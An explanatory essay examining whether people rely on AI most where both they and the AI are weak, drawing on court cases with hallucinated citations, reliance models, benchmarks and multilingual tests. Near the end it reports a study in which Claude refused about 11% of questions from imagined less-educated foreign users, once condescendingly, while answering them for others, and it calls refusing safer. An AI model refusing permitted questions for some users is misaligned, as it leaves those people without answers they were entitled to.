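# Do people rely on AI most where both they and the AI are weak?

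## The claim and its three parts

People now ask AI systems many questions that they would once have worked out for themselves, taken to a professional or left unanswered. Some researchers who study machine advice worry that people may rely on AI most on the subjects they know least. If the AI also makes most of its mistakes on those subjects, the mistakes reach the users least able to notice them.

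A British tax case from 2025, *HMRC v Gunnarsson*, contains the elements of the claim. HMRC, the tax authority, wanted a web developer to repay two pandemic grants meant for the self-employed, and he had no lawyer. The Upper Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, asked him for a skeleton argument, a short written outline of his case. The day before the hearing he filed one that cited three earlier decisions that supported him, each with a name, a year and a reference number. HMRC searched public databases and its own and found that none of them existed. He removed the paragraphs the same day and accepted at the hearing that he had used online AI software for his written submissions. He lost for reasons unrelated to the citations. The judges did not consider him highly culpable, since he had no legal training, was short of time and may not have understood that the material was fictitious.

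The judgment does not record what he typed. The Law Gazette reported another case in which a litigant without a lawyer admitted asking ChatGPT to find cases that could prove their argument. They came back to court with one invented case and three real ones, all four with invented quotations.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) explains that the output is the combination of words the model predicts to be most likely, and that these words can be fluent, properly formatted and false. People usually call such an error a hallucination.

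### Three claims in one

The worry comes apart into three claims:

1. People rely more on AI where they are weaker.
2. The AI is less accurate there.
3. People catch fewer of its errors there.

Gunnarsson's case is consistent with all three parts of the claim but doesn't establish any of them. The first part depends on whether he relied on AI more for tax law than for building websites, which was his trade. The second depends on whether the software makes more mistakes in tax law than in web code, and the third on whether he would have noticed an invented command in a program, given that he missed an invented precedent. A court has no reason to ask about any of this, and one missed error, with nothing to compare it to, is poor evidence about where missed errors cluster.

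Any of the three parts can hold while the other two fail. For example, a traveller who speaks no Portuguese uses a translation app all day in Lisbon and never at home, so he relies on it where he is weak. But the app may be excellent at Portuguese, and if it mistranslates an order, he finds out when the wrong dish arrives.

Suppose someone knows nothing about drug interactions and her chatbot is bad at them too. She is aware of her ignorance, so she seldom asks about them and checks every answer against the leaflet in the packet. She may well catch more errors there than in her own subject, where she skims. Only the second claim is true of her. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) quotes a respondent with a similar attitude, who would never trust ChatGPT on important questions in areas where they had no knowledge. That is one person's remark, and it doesn't show how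 many people act on such a rule.

An example for the third claim alone is a good cook who cannot wire a socket. He has a chatbot plan dinner every evening, but he calls an electrician for wiring. In this example, the chatbot is equally accurate about both. He would notice a recipe that called for ten spoons of salt and miss a wrong cable size, but he never asks the chatbot about cables.

The second claim holds only if the user's and the AI's weaknesses overlap, meaning that the AI is less accurate on the same tasks where the user is less accurate. An AI could just as well do badly on tasks people find easy and well on tasks they find hard. In that case, relying on it where one is weak would be a good habit.

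"Weaker" can also refer either to the subjects a person is worse at or to the people who are worse at a given subject. The worry is mainly about the first. A study that compares trainee doctors with consultants addresses the second, and trainees differ from consultants in age, caution and workload as well as skill, so its results apply to the first only with some care.

### Reliance and the ways it goes wrong

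Reliance is using an AI's output, or letting the AI act, in place of one's own judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, distinguishes this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. A person can distrust a system and still have to use it, as a litigant with a hearing tomorrow and no lawyer may have to. A survey of how much people trust chatbots therefore does not test the first claim.

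Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output. How often someone agrees with the AI doesn't measure either one. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and a user accepts 80 of its answers. The user could have accepted all 80 correct answers, or accepted 60 correct answers and all 20 wrong ones while rejecting the other 20 correct answers.

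To tell these two users apart, an experiment has to record the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts such records into four outcomes. If the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the person either keeps the right answer or switches to the wrong one, and switching counts as over-reliance. If the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the person either switches to the right answer or keeps the wrong one. None of the four outcomes covers cases in which the first answer and the advice are both wrong. That gap matters here because, if people and the AI are weak in the same areas, users who don't know the answer would often receive wrong advice.

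Raees and Papangelis discuss automation bias as one cause of over-reliance. It is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. A radiologist who sees a fracture, reads "no fracture" on the screen and signs the report shows automation bias. Gunnarsson probably did not, since nothing in the judgment suggests that he had evidence against the three citations. He accepted them because he lacked the knowledge to doubt them.

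Choudhury and Chaudhry (2024), in *Large Language Models and User Trust*, apply this distinction to medicine, separating a clinician's ability to detect a model's error from the willingness to look for one. They argue that an expert can check the output and correct it, while people who turn to a model because they lack knowledge, such as a general practitioner with an unusual case of psoriasis, cannot. This is the worry behind the third claim. But even a skilled doctor may accept a suggestion without checking it, because the system has been right before and checking everything could use up the time it was supposed to save. The paper is conceptual and has no data on either point. Still, if skilled people mostly do not check, their skill will not help them much, and the third claim could fail for that reason alone.

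The skill needed to catch an error also depends on the error. Anyone who thinks to search a public database can find out that a precedent does not exist, but recognizing that a real precedent is irrelevant takes some knowledge of the law. In the New South Wales Court of Appeal's *May v Costaras* (2025), a woman without a lawyer read out submissions that she had prepared with AI. Many of the cases on her list were real, but most had little or nothing to do with her dispute, which a database search would not have shown her. The Chief Justice concluded that she plainly did not understand what she was reading.

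The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary applies the third claim in advising judges that AI tools may help them find material they would recognise as correct, but are a poor way to find new information they cannot verify. This advice seems sensible, but the guidance includes no measurements to support it.

### Competence, confidence and the alternative

In the three claims, "weak" and "strong" refer to a person's unaided accuracy, which is how often they are right without the AI. Self-confidence is how likely a person thinks they are to be right, and it can be well above or below their unaided accuracy. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that self-report questionnaires on AI skills measure what people believe about their skill rather than the skill itself.

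This matters because people decide whether to ask for help largely by how good they think they are, but they need actual competence to catch an error. So the first claim could be true of the subjects where people feel weak but false of those where they are weak. For example, someone who is badly wrong about tax law and sure of it will not consult a chatbot. That person counts against the first claim but is still wrong about tax law.

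Whether reliance does any harm depends on what the person would have done without the AI. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) takes the alternative to be the answer the person would have reached alone. It classes the AI's advice as better than, similar to or worse than that answer, and defines over-reliance as trusting advice that is worse. By that standard, a person who swaps their own wrong answer for an equally wrong one from an AI is not over-relying, although they have still accepted something false.

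Without the AI, the person might have decided alone, asked a professional, searched, or left the question open. According to the judges' guidance, a chatbot may be the only source of advice some litigants receive. Even a mediocre AI might be an improvement for them, but it would leave someone who would otherwise have rung a solicitor worse off. Sometimes leaving a gap is best, as with Gunnarsson, who would have done better with no precedents than with three false ones.

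### The Gell-Mann amnesia effect

An everyday form of the worry is older than chatbots. In *Why Speculate*, a speech about the news media, the novelist Michael Crichton (2002) described what he called the Gell-Mann amnesia effect. You read a newspaper story on a subject you know well and find it full of errors, sometimes with cause and effect reversed. Then you turn to the foreign pages and read on as if the rest of the paper were more reliable. Crichton's own example was show business, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's was physics. Crichton had once discussed the effect with Gell-Mann, and he admitted naming it after him because a famous name would make the idea sound more important.

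Crichton's idea is an anecdote about readers, not a finding about AI. He told his audience at the outset that he would offer bald assertions "without any factual support". People now apply the idea to chatbots anyway. In *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*, Nielsen rewrites the passage so that the reader sees the errors in one AI answer, opens a new chat and believes the next. This version keeps the forgetting but loses the detail that Crichton's reader knows one subject and not the other.

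Crichton's story illustrates the third claim, since the same reader catches errors in one field and misses them in another. It doesn't address the first, because the reader goes through the whole paper. It also depends on the opposite of the second, that the paper is about as bad on Palestine as on physics. If the science desk were poor and the foreign desk good, it would be quite reasonable to forget the science errors when reading the foreign news. The inference can fail in the other direction too, since a programmer who finds a chatbot excellent at code hasn't learned much about how good it is at tax law.

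### Why averages hide the problem

Developers often report an AI's accuracy as a single score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) warn that such scores can hide large differences between subdomains, making a model look broadly competent when its strengths are concentrated in a few. They propose also reporting a measure of how evenly the model performs across subdomains.

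Suppose a test has 900 questions on common topics and 100 on rare ones, and the AI gets 95% of the common ones right and 45% of the rare ones. It answers 855 plus 45 questions correctly out of 1,000, for an overall accuracy of 90%. That figure is correct for this mix of questions, but a user who asks only rare questions will get wrong answers more often than right ones. If the third claim also holds, she won't be able to tell this from her own experience.

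Averages over people can mislead in the same way. If nine users in ten gain a little from an AI and the tenth loses as much as the nine gain combined, the average effect is zero. The average alone cannot show whether the tenth user was the weakest.

### What each kind of evidence can test

No single kind of study tests all three claims well. The table includes partial driving automation, in which a system steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over.

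| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical models | When the three claims together would do harm | Whether any of them is true |
| Tests of AI systems | Claim 2, if someone also measures what users find hard | How people use the answers |
| Laboratory experiments on AI advice | Claims 1 and 3 | Whether people act the same way on their own questions |
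| Diagnostic studies with clinicians of different experience | Claim 3, between people | Claim 1, where every reader has to see the AI's opinion |
| Trials with the public | The combined result against an alternative | Which claim explains the result |
| Workplace experiments | The combined result for weaker and stronger workers | Often, which errors the workers caught |
| Observation of partial driving automation | Claim 1 through when drivers switch it on, claim 2 through when it fails | How well each driver would have driven alone |
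| Court filings | That some errors got past their users | How many errors users caught before filing |
| Surveys | Claim 1, as people report it | Actual skill, as against belief about it |

Experiments come closest to isolating a single claim, but they mostly study novices. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 studied novices and only two studied people with experience of the domain or of AI. Studies of novices can't show how experts differ, but they can show how the same person behaves on questions she finds easy and questions she finds hard, which is the comparison the worry is mainly about.

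## Theory: when relying on AI where one is weak helps and when it harms

Even if all three claims are true of someone, she may still be better off with AI than without it. If she gets a kind of question right three times in ten, she gains by handing it to an AI that gets it right six times in ten, even if the subject is the AI's worst. A small model shows when relying on AI in this way helps and when it harms.

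### The model

Sort her tasks into types. For each type, let h be her unaided accuracy, a the AI's accuracy and r the share of tasks on which she relies on the AI. Assume that, within a type, her choice to rely is unrelated to whether the AI happens to be right. Each task she hands over then swaps an accuracy of h for an accuracy of a. With E[ ] for the average over all her tasks:

Gain over working alone = E[r(a − h)]

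If the AI is at least as accurate as she is on every type, every term in this average is zero or positive, so no pattern of reliance can make her worse off.

The answers she relies on are not a fair sample of the AI's work, though. Their accuracy is E[ra]/E[r], which works out as:

Accuracy of the answers relied on = E[a] + Cov(r, a)/E[r]

The covariance Cov(r, a) is negative when r tends to be high where a is low. If she relies on the AI more where she is weaker, and the AI is less accurate there, she gets worse answers than its average score suggests.

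*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) derives a similar shortfall without any choice by the user. In the model, an AI has the right answer at scattered points and interpolates between them, so its errors are largest in the middle of wide gaps. Gans compares this to a bridge that alternates spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but 80% of the distance is still on the long ones. So an AI can do worse for its users than its average score would lead them to expect, even if they rely on it equally for everything.

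The assumption about choices within a type is strong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their final accuracy could be 100% if they override only its errors, or 33.3% if they override only its correct answers. With two possible answers and overrides unrelated to correctness, it would be 55.6%. Real users' overrides may be close to random. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right in 75% of trials, an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. A random override would have been three times as likely.

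### A worked example

Take three equally common types of task, which the user finds easy, medium and hard.

| Task | Reliance r | AI's accuracy a | Unaided accuracy h | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.2 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 85% | 70% | 77.5% |
| Hard | 0.8 | 60% | 30% | 54% |
| Average | 0.5 | 80% | 65% | 75.5% |

The AI is right on 80% of all tasks but on only 73% of those where she relies on it, because she brings it so many hard ones. She still rises from 65% to 75.5%. Spreading the same amount of reliance differently would improve the answers she relies on and leave her worse off:

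| Where she relies on the AI | Accuracy of the answers she relies on | Her final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly on easy tasks (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) | 87% | 69.5% |
| Equally on all (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 80% | 72.5% |
| Mostly on hard tasks (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) | 73% | 75.5% |

Anyone who checked only the AI answers she relied on would rank these three habits in the reverse of their correct order. Her mistake in this example is relying on the AI too little, since she would reach 80% by letting it answer every question.

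If the AI is instead right on only 20% of the hard tasks, relying on it lowers her overall accuracy slightly, from 65% to about 64.8%. She hands over 80% of the hard tasks, and her chance of getting each one right falls by ten percentage points, which slightly outweighs her gain on the medium tasks. The answers she relies on are right barely half the time. Someone comparing averages would still recommend the AI to her, because it averages 66.7%, a little more than she does alone.

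The harm here is small, and it arises only because the AI does worse on the hard tasks than a user who already gets 70% of them wrong. Relying on AI where one is weak is often right. It does harm only if the AI is even weaker than the user, or if the user could have turned to something better than her own judgement.

With this worse AI, she could have reached 70% by using it for every medium task and no hard ones. She could still have used it for half of all tasks by handing over half of the easy ones, since she and the AI are equally good at those. Her loss of about five points therefore comes entirely from using the AI for the wrong tasks. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate this kind of loss from the loss due to relying on AI too much or too little overall. They count reliance only where the person and the AI disagree,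 since following advice one already agrees with changes nothing.

Relying on AI where one is strong can also do harm. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, use a model close to this one and give a hypothetical example in which doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. On half the records, the doctors are off by 1 grade on average and the algorithm by 0.35, yet the doctors give their own judgement 90% of the weight. On the other half, the doctors are off by 0.5 and the algorithm by 0.65, yet the doctors give the algorithm 90% of the weight. The combined grades are off by 0.79 on average, which is worse than the doctors alone (0.75) or the algorithm alone (0.5). If the doctors give the algorithm three quarters of the weight on the records they grade badly and one quarter on the rest, the error falls to 0.53.

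In another of their examples, the doctors and the algorithm are weak on the same half of the records. The doctors are off by 1.48 grades on that half and 0.02 on the other, and the algorithm by 0.53 and 0.47. With the same sensible weights, the pair is off by 0.45 overall, which is less than either alone. The numbers are made up, but they are enough to prove that an overlap of weaknesses need not do harm.

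### When the alternative is a professional

So far the user's alternative to the AI has been her own judgement. The AI that is right on 60% of the hard tasks can harm her if she would otherwise have taken all of those tasks to a professional who is right 90% of the time. Without the AI, she would be right on 85% of all her tasks. With it, she takes only a fifth of the hard tasks to the professional and gives the rest to the AI, so she is right on 79.5% overall. The same AI, relied on to the same extent, now lowers her accuracy by 5.5 points, whereas it raised it by 10.5 when her alternative was her own judgement.

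Most people would not pay a professional for every hard question. The AI helps her on the hard tasks she gives it if she would otherwise have taken fewer than half of them to the professional and guessed at the others. If she would have taken more than half to the professional, the AI harms her on those tasks. Many experiments compare the AI only with people's unaided accuracy, which would miss this kind of harm.

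Leaving a question open is harder to score because a blank is neither right nor wrong. Gans gives the outside option a value of zero and makes errors more harmful as the stakes rise. In the simplest version of that idea, a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and using the AI beats leaving a blank only if the AI's accuracy, a, is above k/(1 + k). If an error loses as much as a right answer gains, the AI has to be right more than half the time. If an error loses four times as much, the AI has to be right more than 80% of the time, and using one that is right 60% of the time is worse than leaving a blank.

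### Catching errors

A user who checks can do better than r(a − h). Let t be how often she switches to the AI's answer when it is right and hers is wrong, and w how often she switches when it is wrong and hers is right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for accuracy with AI advice that rearranges to:

Accuracy = h + (1 − h)·a·t − h·(1 − a)·w

It assumes that the user's errors and the AI's are independent and that she keeps any answer the AI agrees with. If t and w both equal r, it reduces to h + r(a − h), so the simpler model describes a user who cannot tell good advice from bad.

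A person who can partly tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones can gain from an AI that is less accurate than she is. Suppose she does the hard tasks with the AI that is right only 20% of the time, and accepts 80% of its right answers when her own are wrong. She breaks even if she accepts about 47% of its wrong answers, and gains if she accepts fewer.

Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, Berger and colleagues estimate that people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 20% of the cases where it was wrong and they were right. People had some ability to tell when to switch, but in both kinds of cases they usually kept their first answer.

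The formula also shows why the third claim is plausible even for a careful user. If her errors are independent of the AI's, she knows the right answer to a share h of the questions it gets wrong, which in the example is 95% on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones. She may notice that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one, but she may then still answer incorrectly. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 low-confidence questions after seeing a model's two candidate answers. They adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, their own answer was right only 28.9% of the time.

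Independence is the generous case. Suppose instead that she and the AI share their misconceptions, so that every hard question the AI gets wrong is one she gets wrong too, in the same way. With the AI at 60% and her at 30%, both are right on 30% of the hard questions, only the AI is right on another 30%, and both are wrong on the remaining 40%. No error of the AI's ever contradicts anything she believes. She can compare each answer with what she knows or wave them all through, and she will catch the same number of errors, which is none. To catch one she would need a source that doesn't share the misconception, such as a colleague or a database. (With independent errors, perfect checking would have added almost ten points on these tasks.)

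People and AI systems seem to share some errors. Berger and colleagues looked at cases where one person was right and the AI was wrong, and checked what a second person had answered without seeing the AI's advice. The second person disagreed with the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, slightly below chance. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. Many people evidently get the same questions wrong as an AI does, though this may be because the questions are hard rather than because of a specific shared belief.

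Agreement with an AI can also make people overconfident. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a worker who shares some of the AI's evidence but treats its recommendation as independent, and so counts the shared evidence twice. Sharing evidence differs from sharing weaknesses, since the shared evidence can be good. Suppose the worker already has 90% of the AI's evidence, gives its advice full weight and is right 76% of the time alone. By the paper's formulas, an AI that is right less than about 74% of the time would lower the worker's accuracy. Seeing the advice would never lower the accuracy of a worker who allowed for the shared evidence.

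It is unclear how often this happens. Kong and colleagues fitted the model to data from ChatBench, an experiment in which crowd workers answered exam questions before and after seeing the output of one of two 2024 language models. The estimated share of common evidence was about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. The workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, so double-counting could do them little harm. Their accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%.

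### Why reliance should rise as skill falls

If the AI's accuracy a is fixed, a − h rises by one point for each point the user's skill h falls, so a sensible user relies on the AI more where she is weaker. She cannot observe a or h, but her trust in the AI serves as a rough estimate of a, and her self-confidence as a rough estimate of h.

Researchers studying factory automation had found much the same rule long before chatbots. John Lee and Neville Moray reported in 1994 that operators' use of automatic controllers followed their trust in the automation minus their self-confidence in controlling the process by hand. The work grew out of Lee's 1992 doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant with three automatic controllers and repeatedly rated their trust and self-confidence. A statistical model using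 the two ratings accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the controllers. That range somewhat overstates the ratings' contribution, because the model also included a fixed bias for each operator towards or away from automation. In a further experiment, operators monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) found a similar pattern with a language model. In the study, 200 people planned events such as a camping trip. They were more likely to ask for the AI's advice when they had low confidence in themselves and high confidence in the AI.

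Reliance should rise as skill falls, but some evidence shows that it does not always do so. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) used the same kind of simulated plant and introduced disturbances that made manual control harder. Very few operators switched to automatic control, and they kept to manual even when it led to a catastrophic failure. When the automation failed instead, they did take over by hand. Switching took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so effort doesn't explain their reluctance to use automatic control. Berger and colleagues compared people of different skill and likewise found that weak performers did not systematically take more of the AI's advice than strong ones.

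Someone who follows the rule can still go wrong if she trusts the AI equally on every type of task. In the earlier example, the AI is right on 95% of easy tasks, 85% of medium ones and 20% of hard ones. Suppose she knows her own accuracy on each type (95%, 70% and 30%) but only the AI's average, 66.7%. She then keeps the easy and medium tasks and hands over all the hard ones, which lowers her overall accuracy from the 65% she would get alone to 61.7%. Handing over only the medium tasks would have raised it to 70%.

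She lacks what Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, call resolution and functional specificity, meaning trust that varies with the system's capability and from one function to another. In Gans's example, someone who can see the pylons can cross the short spans and avoid the long ones, and so gets some use from a bridge that would be too dangerous to cross blind. Similarly, a chatbot's user needs to know which subjects it is bad at, but this is hard to learn in subjects where the user can't judge its answers.

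### Three causes of reliance

People who are weak at a task might rely on AI more because they feel unsure, because they are unskilled, or because they have nobody else to ask. These causes often occur together, but they have different effects.

Low self-confidence can lead even skilled people to rely on AI. A programmer who is right 95% of the time but thinks they are right only 60% of the time will defer to an AI that is right 85% of the time, and their accuracy will fall by ten percentage points. People who are unaware of gaps in their knowledge make the opposite mistake, because they see no reason to ask for help.

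People can rely on AI simply because they cannot do a task themselves. Peh and colleagues, who design tests on which candidates may use AI, assume that a candidate who can do the human part of a task passes, and that one who cannot submits the AI's own output. In this section's notation, her accuracy is then h + (1 − h)a, which is never lower than h. Even the AI that is right on 20% of the hard tasks would raise the user's accuracy on them from 30% to 44%, because she would use it only on tasks she would otherwise fail. The assumption was made for designing exams, and outside them it would require people to know, for each task, when they are about to fail.

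People with nobody else to ask can rely heavily on AI even when they have little trust in it. A litigant with a hearing tomorrow and no lawyer is one example. Such reliance is weak evidence of how accurate they think the AI is. The fair comparison is between the AI's answer and what they would have had without it, which is a guess or no answer at all.

If weaker people use AI more, the reason could be their low skill, their doubts about their skill, or a lack of other people to ask. Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one factor at a time. Telling people their scores on a practice test would change how unsure they feel without making them any better at the task. A free advice line staffed by lawyers would give them someone else to ask without changing their skill or self-confidence.

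## Tests of AI systems: are they less accurate where their users are?

The worked examples used made-up accuracies. Testing the second claim on real AI systems requires measuring both the AI's accuracy and people's unaided accuracy on the same tasks, but many tests measure only the AI's.

People and AI systems could be less accurate on the same questions for several reasons. Some tasks are hard for both, such as seeing the road in glare or darkness. Some subjects have little written about them, so both models and people have little to learn from. A model may also give worse answers to people who seem uneducated or who write poor English. And beginners sometimes ask questions that contain a mistake, which the model may accept.

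### Tasks that people find hard

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared the errors of 32 language models with how difficult people find the same tasks. There were five kinds of task: adding numbers, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city near a given place, answering science questions and transforming text, for instance by putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. The researchers asked people how likely a person was to fail, and used the answers to rate every item's difficulty from 0 to 100. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, a seven-letter anagram scored 50, and naming the largest city within 98 km of Altea scored 93.

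The models were right less often on items with higher scores, in nearly every case. But there was almost no level of difficulty at which they stopped making errors. None of Meta's LLaMA models reached 60% even on the easiest items, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard ones. A model of that period might add two 50-digit numbers correctly and then fail to add 3913 and 92. (GPT-4 did come close to a safe zone in science, with almost perfect results up to medium difficulty.)

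These percentages are out of date. The newest models in the comparison came out in 2023, and Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. Their scale also measures what people expect to find hard, which is closer to self-confidence than to unaided accuracy.

In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) recorded how well people did on a newer test. Each of its 200 puzzles gives three clues to different senses of one Dutch word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession all lead to *advocaat*. Three people tried each puzzle, and 54% of their answers were right. The table shows how two OpenAI models did on the same puzzles, the newer one with its reasoning set to the maximum.

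| People who solved the puzzle | Number of puzzles | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 43 | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 78.9% | 95.3% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows halved in about fifteen months, from 47.5 points to 22.8. But the remaining errors were more concentrated on the puzzles people found hard. The 43 puzzles that nobody solved are about a fifth of the test but account for 36% of GPT-4.1's errors and 53% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The newer model is wrong about six times as often on these as on the puzzles everyone solved. So the second claim holds here, even for a strong recent model. Asking the model would still help someone who is stumped, because it will usually give her the right answer and she would otherwise have none.

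Familiarity seems to partly explain the overlap. Both people and models did better when the answer was a word that appears often in Dutch newspapers.

When whole tasks are compared, rather than single questions, human and model scores are moderately correlated. *HUME* (2025) compares people and models on 19 combinations of task and language, mostly to see how well the models represent the meaning of text. The rank correlation between human and model scores was 0.52 overall and 0.47 for GPT-5. A value of 1 would mean that the tasks ranked in the same order for people and models, and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated.

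Task difficulty can also be measured by how long a task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a human expert needs for each of its tasks, most of them in software, and fits a curve to each AI's successes and failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's "time horizon" as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. AI systems fail more often on longer tasks, but the relationship is uneven. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for the AIs. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with human time.

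The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of how weak they are at it. A task can take a day because it is tedious, and METR's expert times don't show how a novice would do or fully show how often experts fail. ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that METR averaged only the times of successful human attempts. Taking the failed attempts into account raises the estimated horizons by 28% to 47%.

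The horizon also grows quickly, doubling every four months in METR's original plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, tasks at the limit of an AI's ability become eight times as long in a year, so a user who carefully learned those limits a year ago will now be wrong about them.

### Subjects with little text behind them

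In law, language models tend to be more accurate about well-known cases than obscure ones. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) put more than 800,000 queries about American federal cases to four models. On direct, checkable questions about randomly chosen cases, the share of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models did best on Supreme Court cases, worse on appeals court cases and worst on cases from the district courts, where most federal lawsuits begin. When GPT-4 had to name the judge who wrote an opinion, it was wrong for 80% of Supreme Court cases, 95% of appeals cases and 92% of district cases. Among Supreme Court cases, error rates fell sharply only for roughly the most prominent tenth.

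Some results showed the opposite pattern. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave a wrong citation for 69% of Supreme Court cases but only 27% of district court cases. Among the appeals courts, the models did worst on the one for the District of Columbia, which lawyers generally regard as the most influential.

Dahl and colleagues conclude that the risks are highest for the people who could benefit most, such as litigants without a lawyer, but they tested no litigants. A layperson probably knows almost nothing about any tax precedent, famous or obscure, so her own accuracy may hardly differ between them. The results do support the claim that she will tend to ask the kinds of questions these models answered poorly, since few people's disputes depend on the Supreme Court's best-known decisions. The models also answered without searching any sources. A current chatbot that can search a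 legal database has a better chance with an obscure case, although Dahl and colleagues warn that searching introduces other errors, for example when the database holds conflicting or outdated decisions.

People do not always find thinly documented subjects hard. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) compares people and models on Japanese quiz questions. The models' accuracy dropped greatly when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while people's accuracy hardly changed. Users may well be able to answer questions like these without the model's help.

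The largest gaps in accuracy are in languages with little written text. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 98.6% on a test of linguistic ability in the languages with the most text and 66.7% in those with the least. Guessing would have scored 50%. In *Left Behind* (2026), models scored 13.8 to 16.7 points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. The one model designed to cover many languages did worst on the languages it was supposed to support, and produced a related but wrong language.

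The gap between languages depends heavily on which model a person can get. *HealMed* (2026) covers medical questions in nine languages. The strongest proprietary models averaged between 79% and 84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while no open or specialised medical model got above 60%. The best open model, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, scored 21.7 points lower in those three languages than in the other six, which included English, German and Chinese. A Zulu speaker who relies on a free model could therefore get much worse medical answers than a German speaker using the same one.

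AI translation is improving most for languages with little text. In *M-GATE* (2026), their average scores rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive models, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. Scores for languages with plenty of text rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had little room left to rise.

Whether the user and the AI are both weak here depends on what the user is doing. A Zulu speaker with a medical question knows Zulu well and would spot a clumsy sentence at once. She may still miss a medical error, and she probably has fewer sources in her own language to check the answer against. A visitor who uses the same model to translate a Zulu prescription is weak in Zulu, as the model is, and can't see its mistakes.

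### Who is asking

An AI can also answer the same question less accurately for weaker users. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this by placing a short biography of an imaginary user before each multiple-choice question. The imaginary users varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 answered 817 questions that target common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams, both with and without the biographies.

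On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. On the science questions, only Claude's accuracy fell clearly for less educated users. Llama 3's drop was only marginally significant, and GPT-4's small drops could have been chance. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

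Claude also declined to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography of the user. In one refusal, it told the user that the terminology seemed outside the experience of life in a small village. Refusing is safer than answering wrongly, but Claude would answer the same questions correctly for other people.

Real users rarely give a biography before asking a science question, and a language model wrote most of the biographies in the study, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues admit are caricatures. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might gradually build up a similar picture of its user. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the work in a conference's proceedings in March 2026, but the three models they tested were by then about two years old or older, so the size of the effect could be quite different in current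 chatbots.

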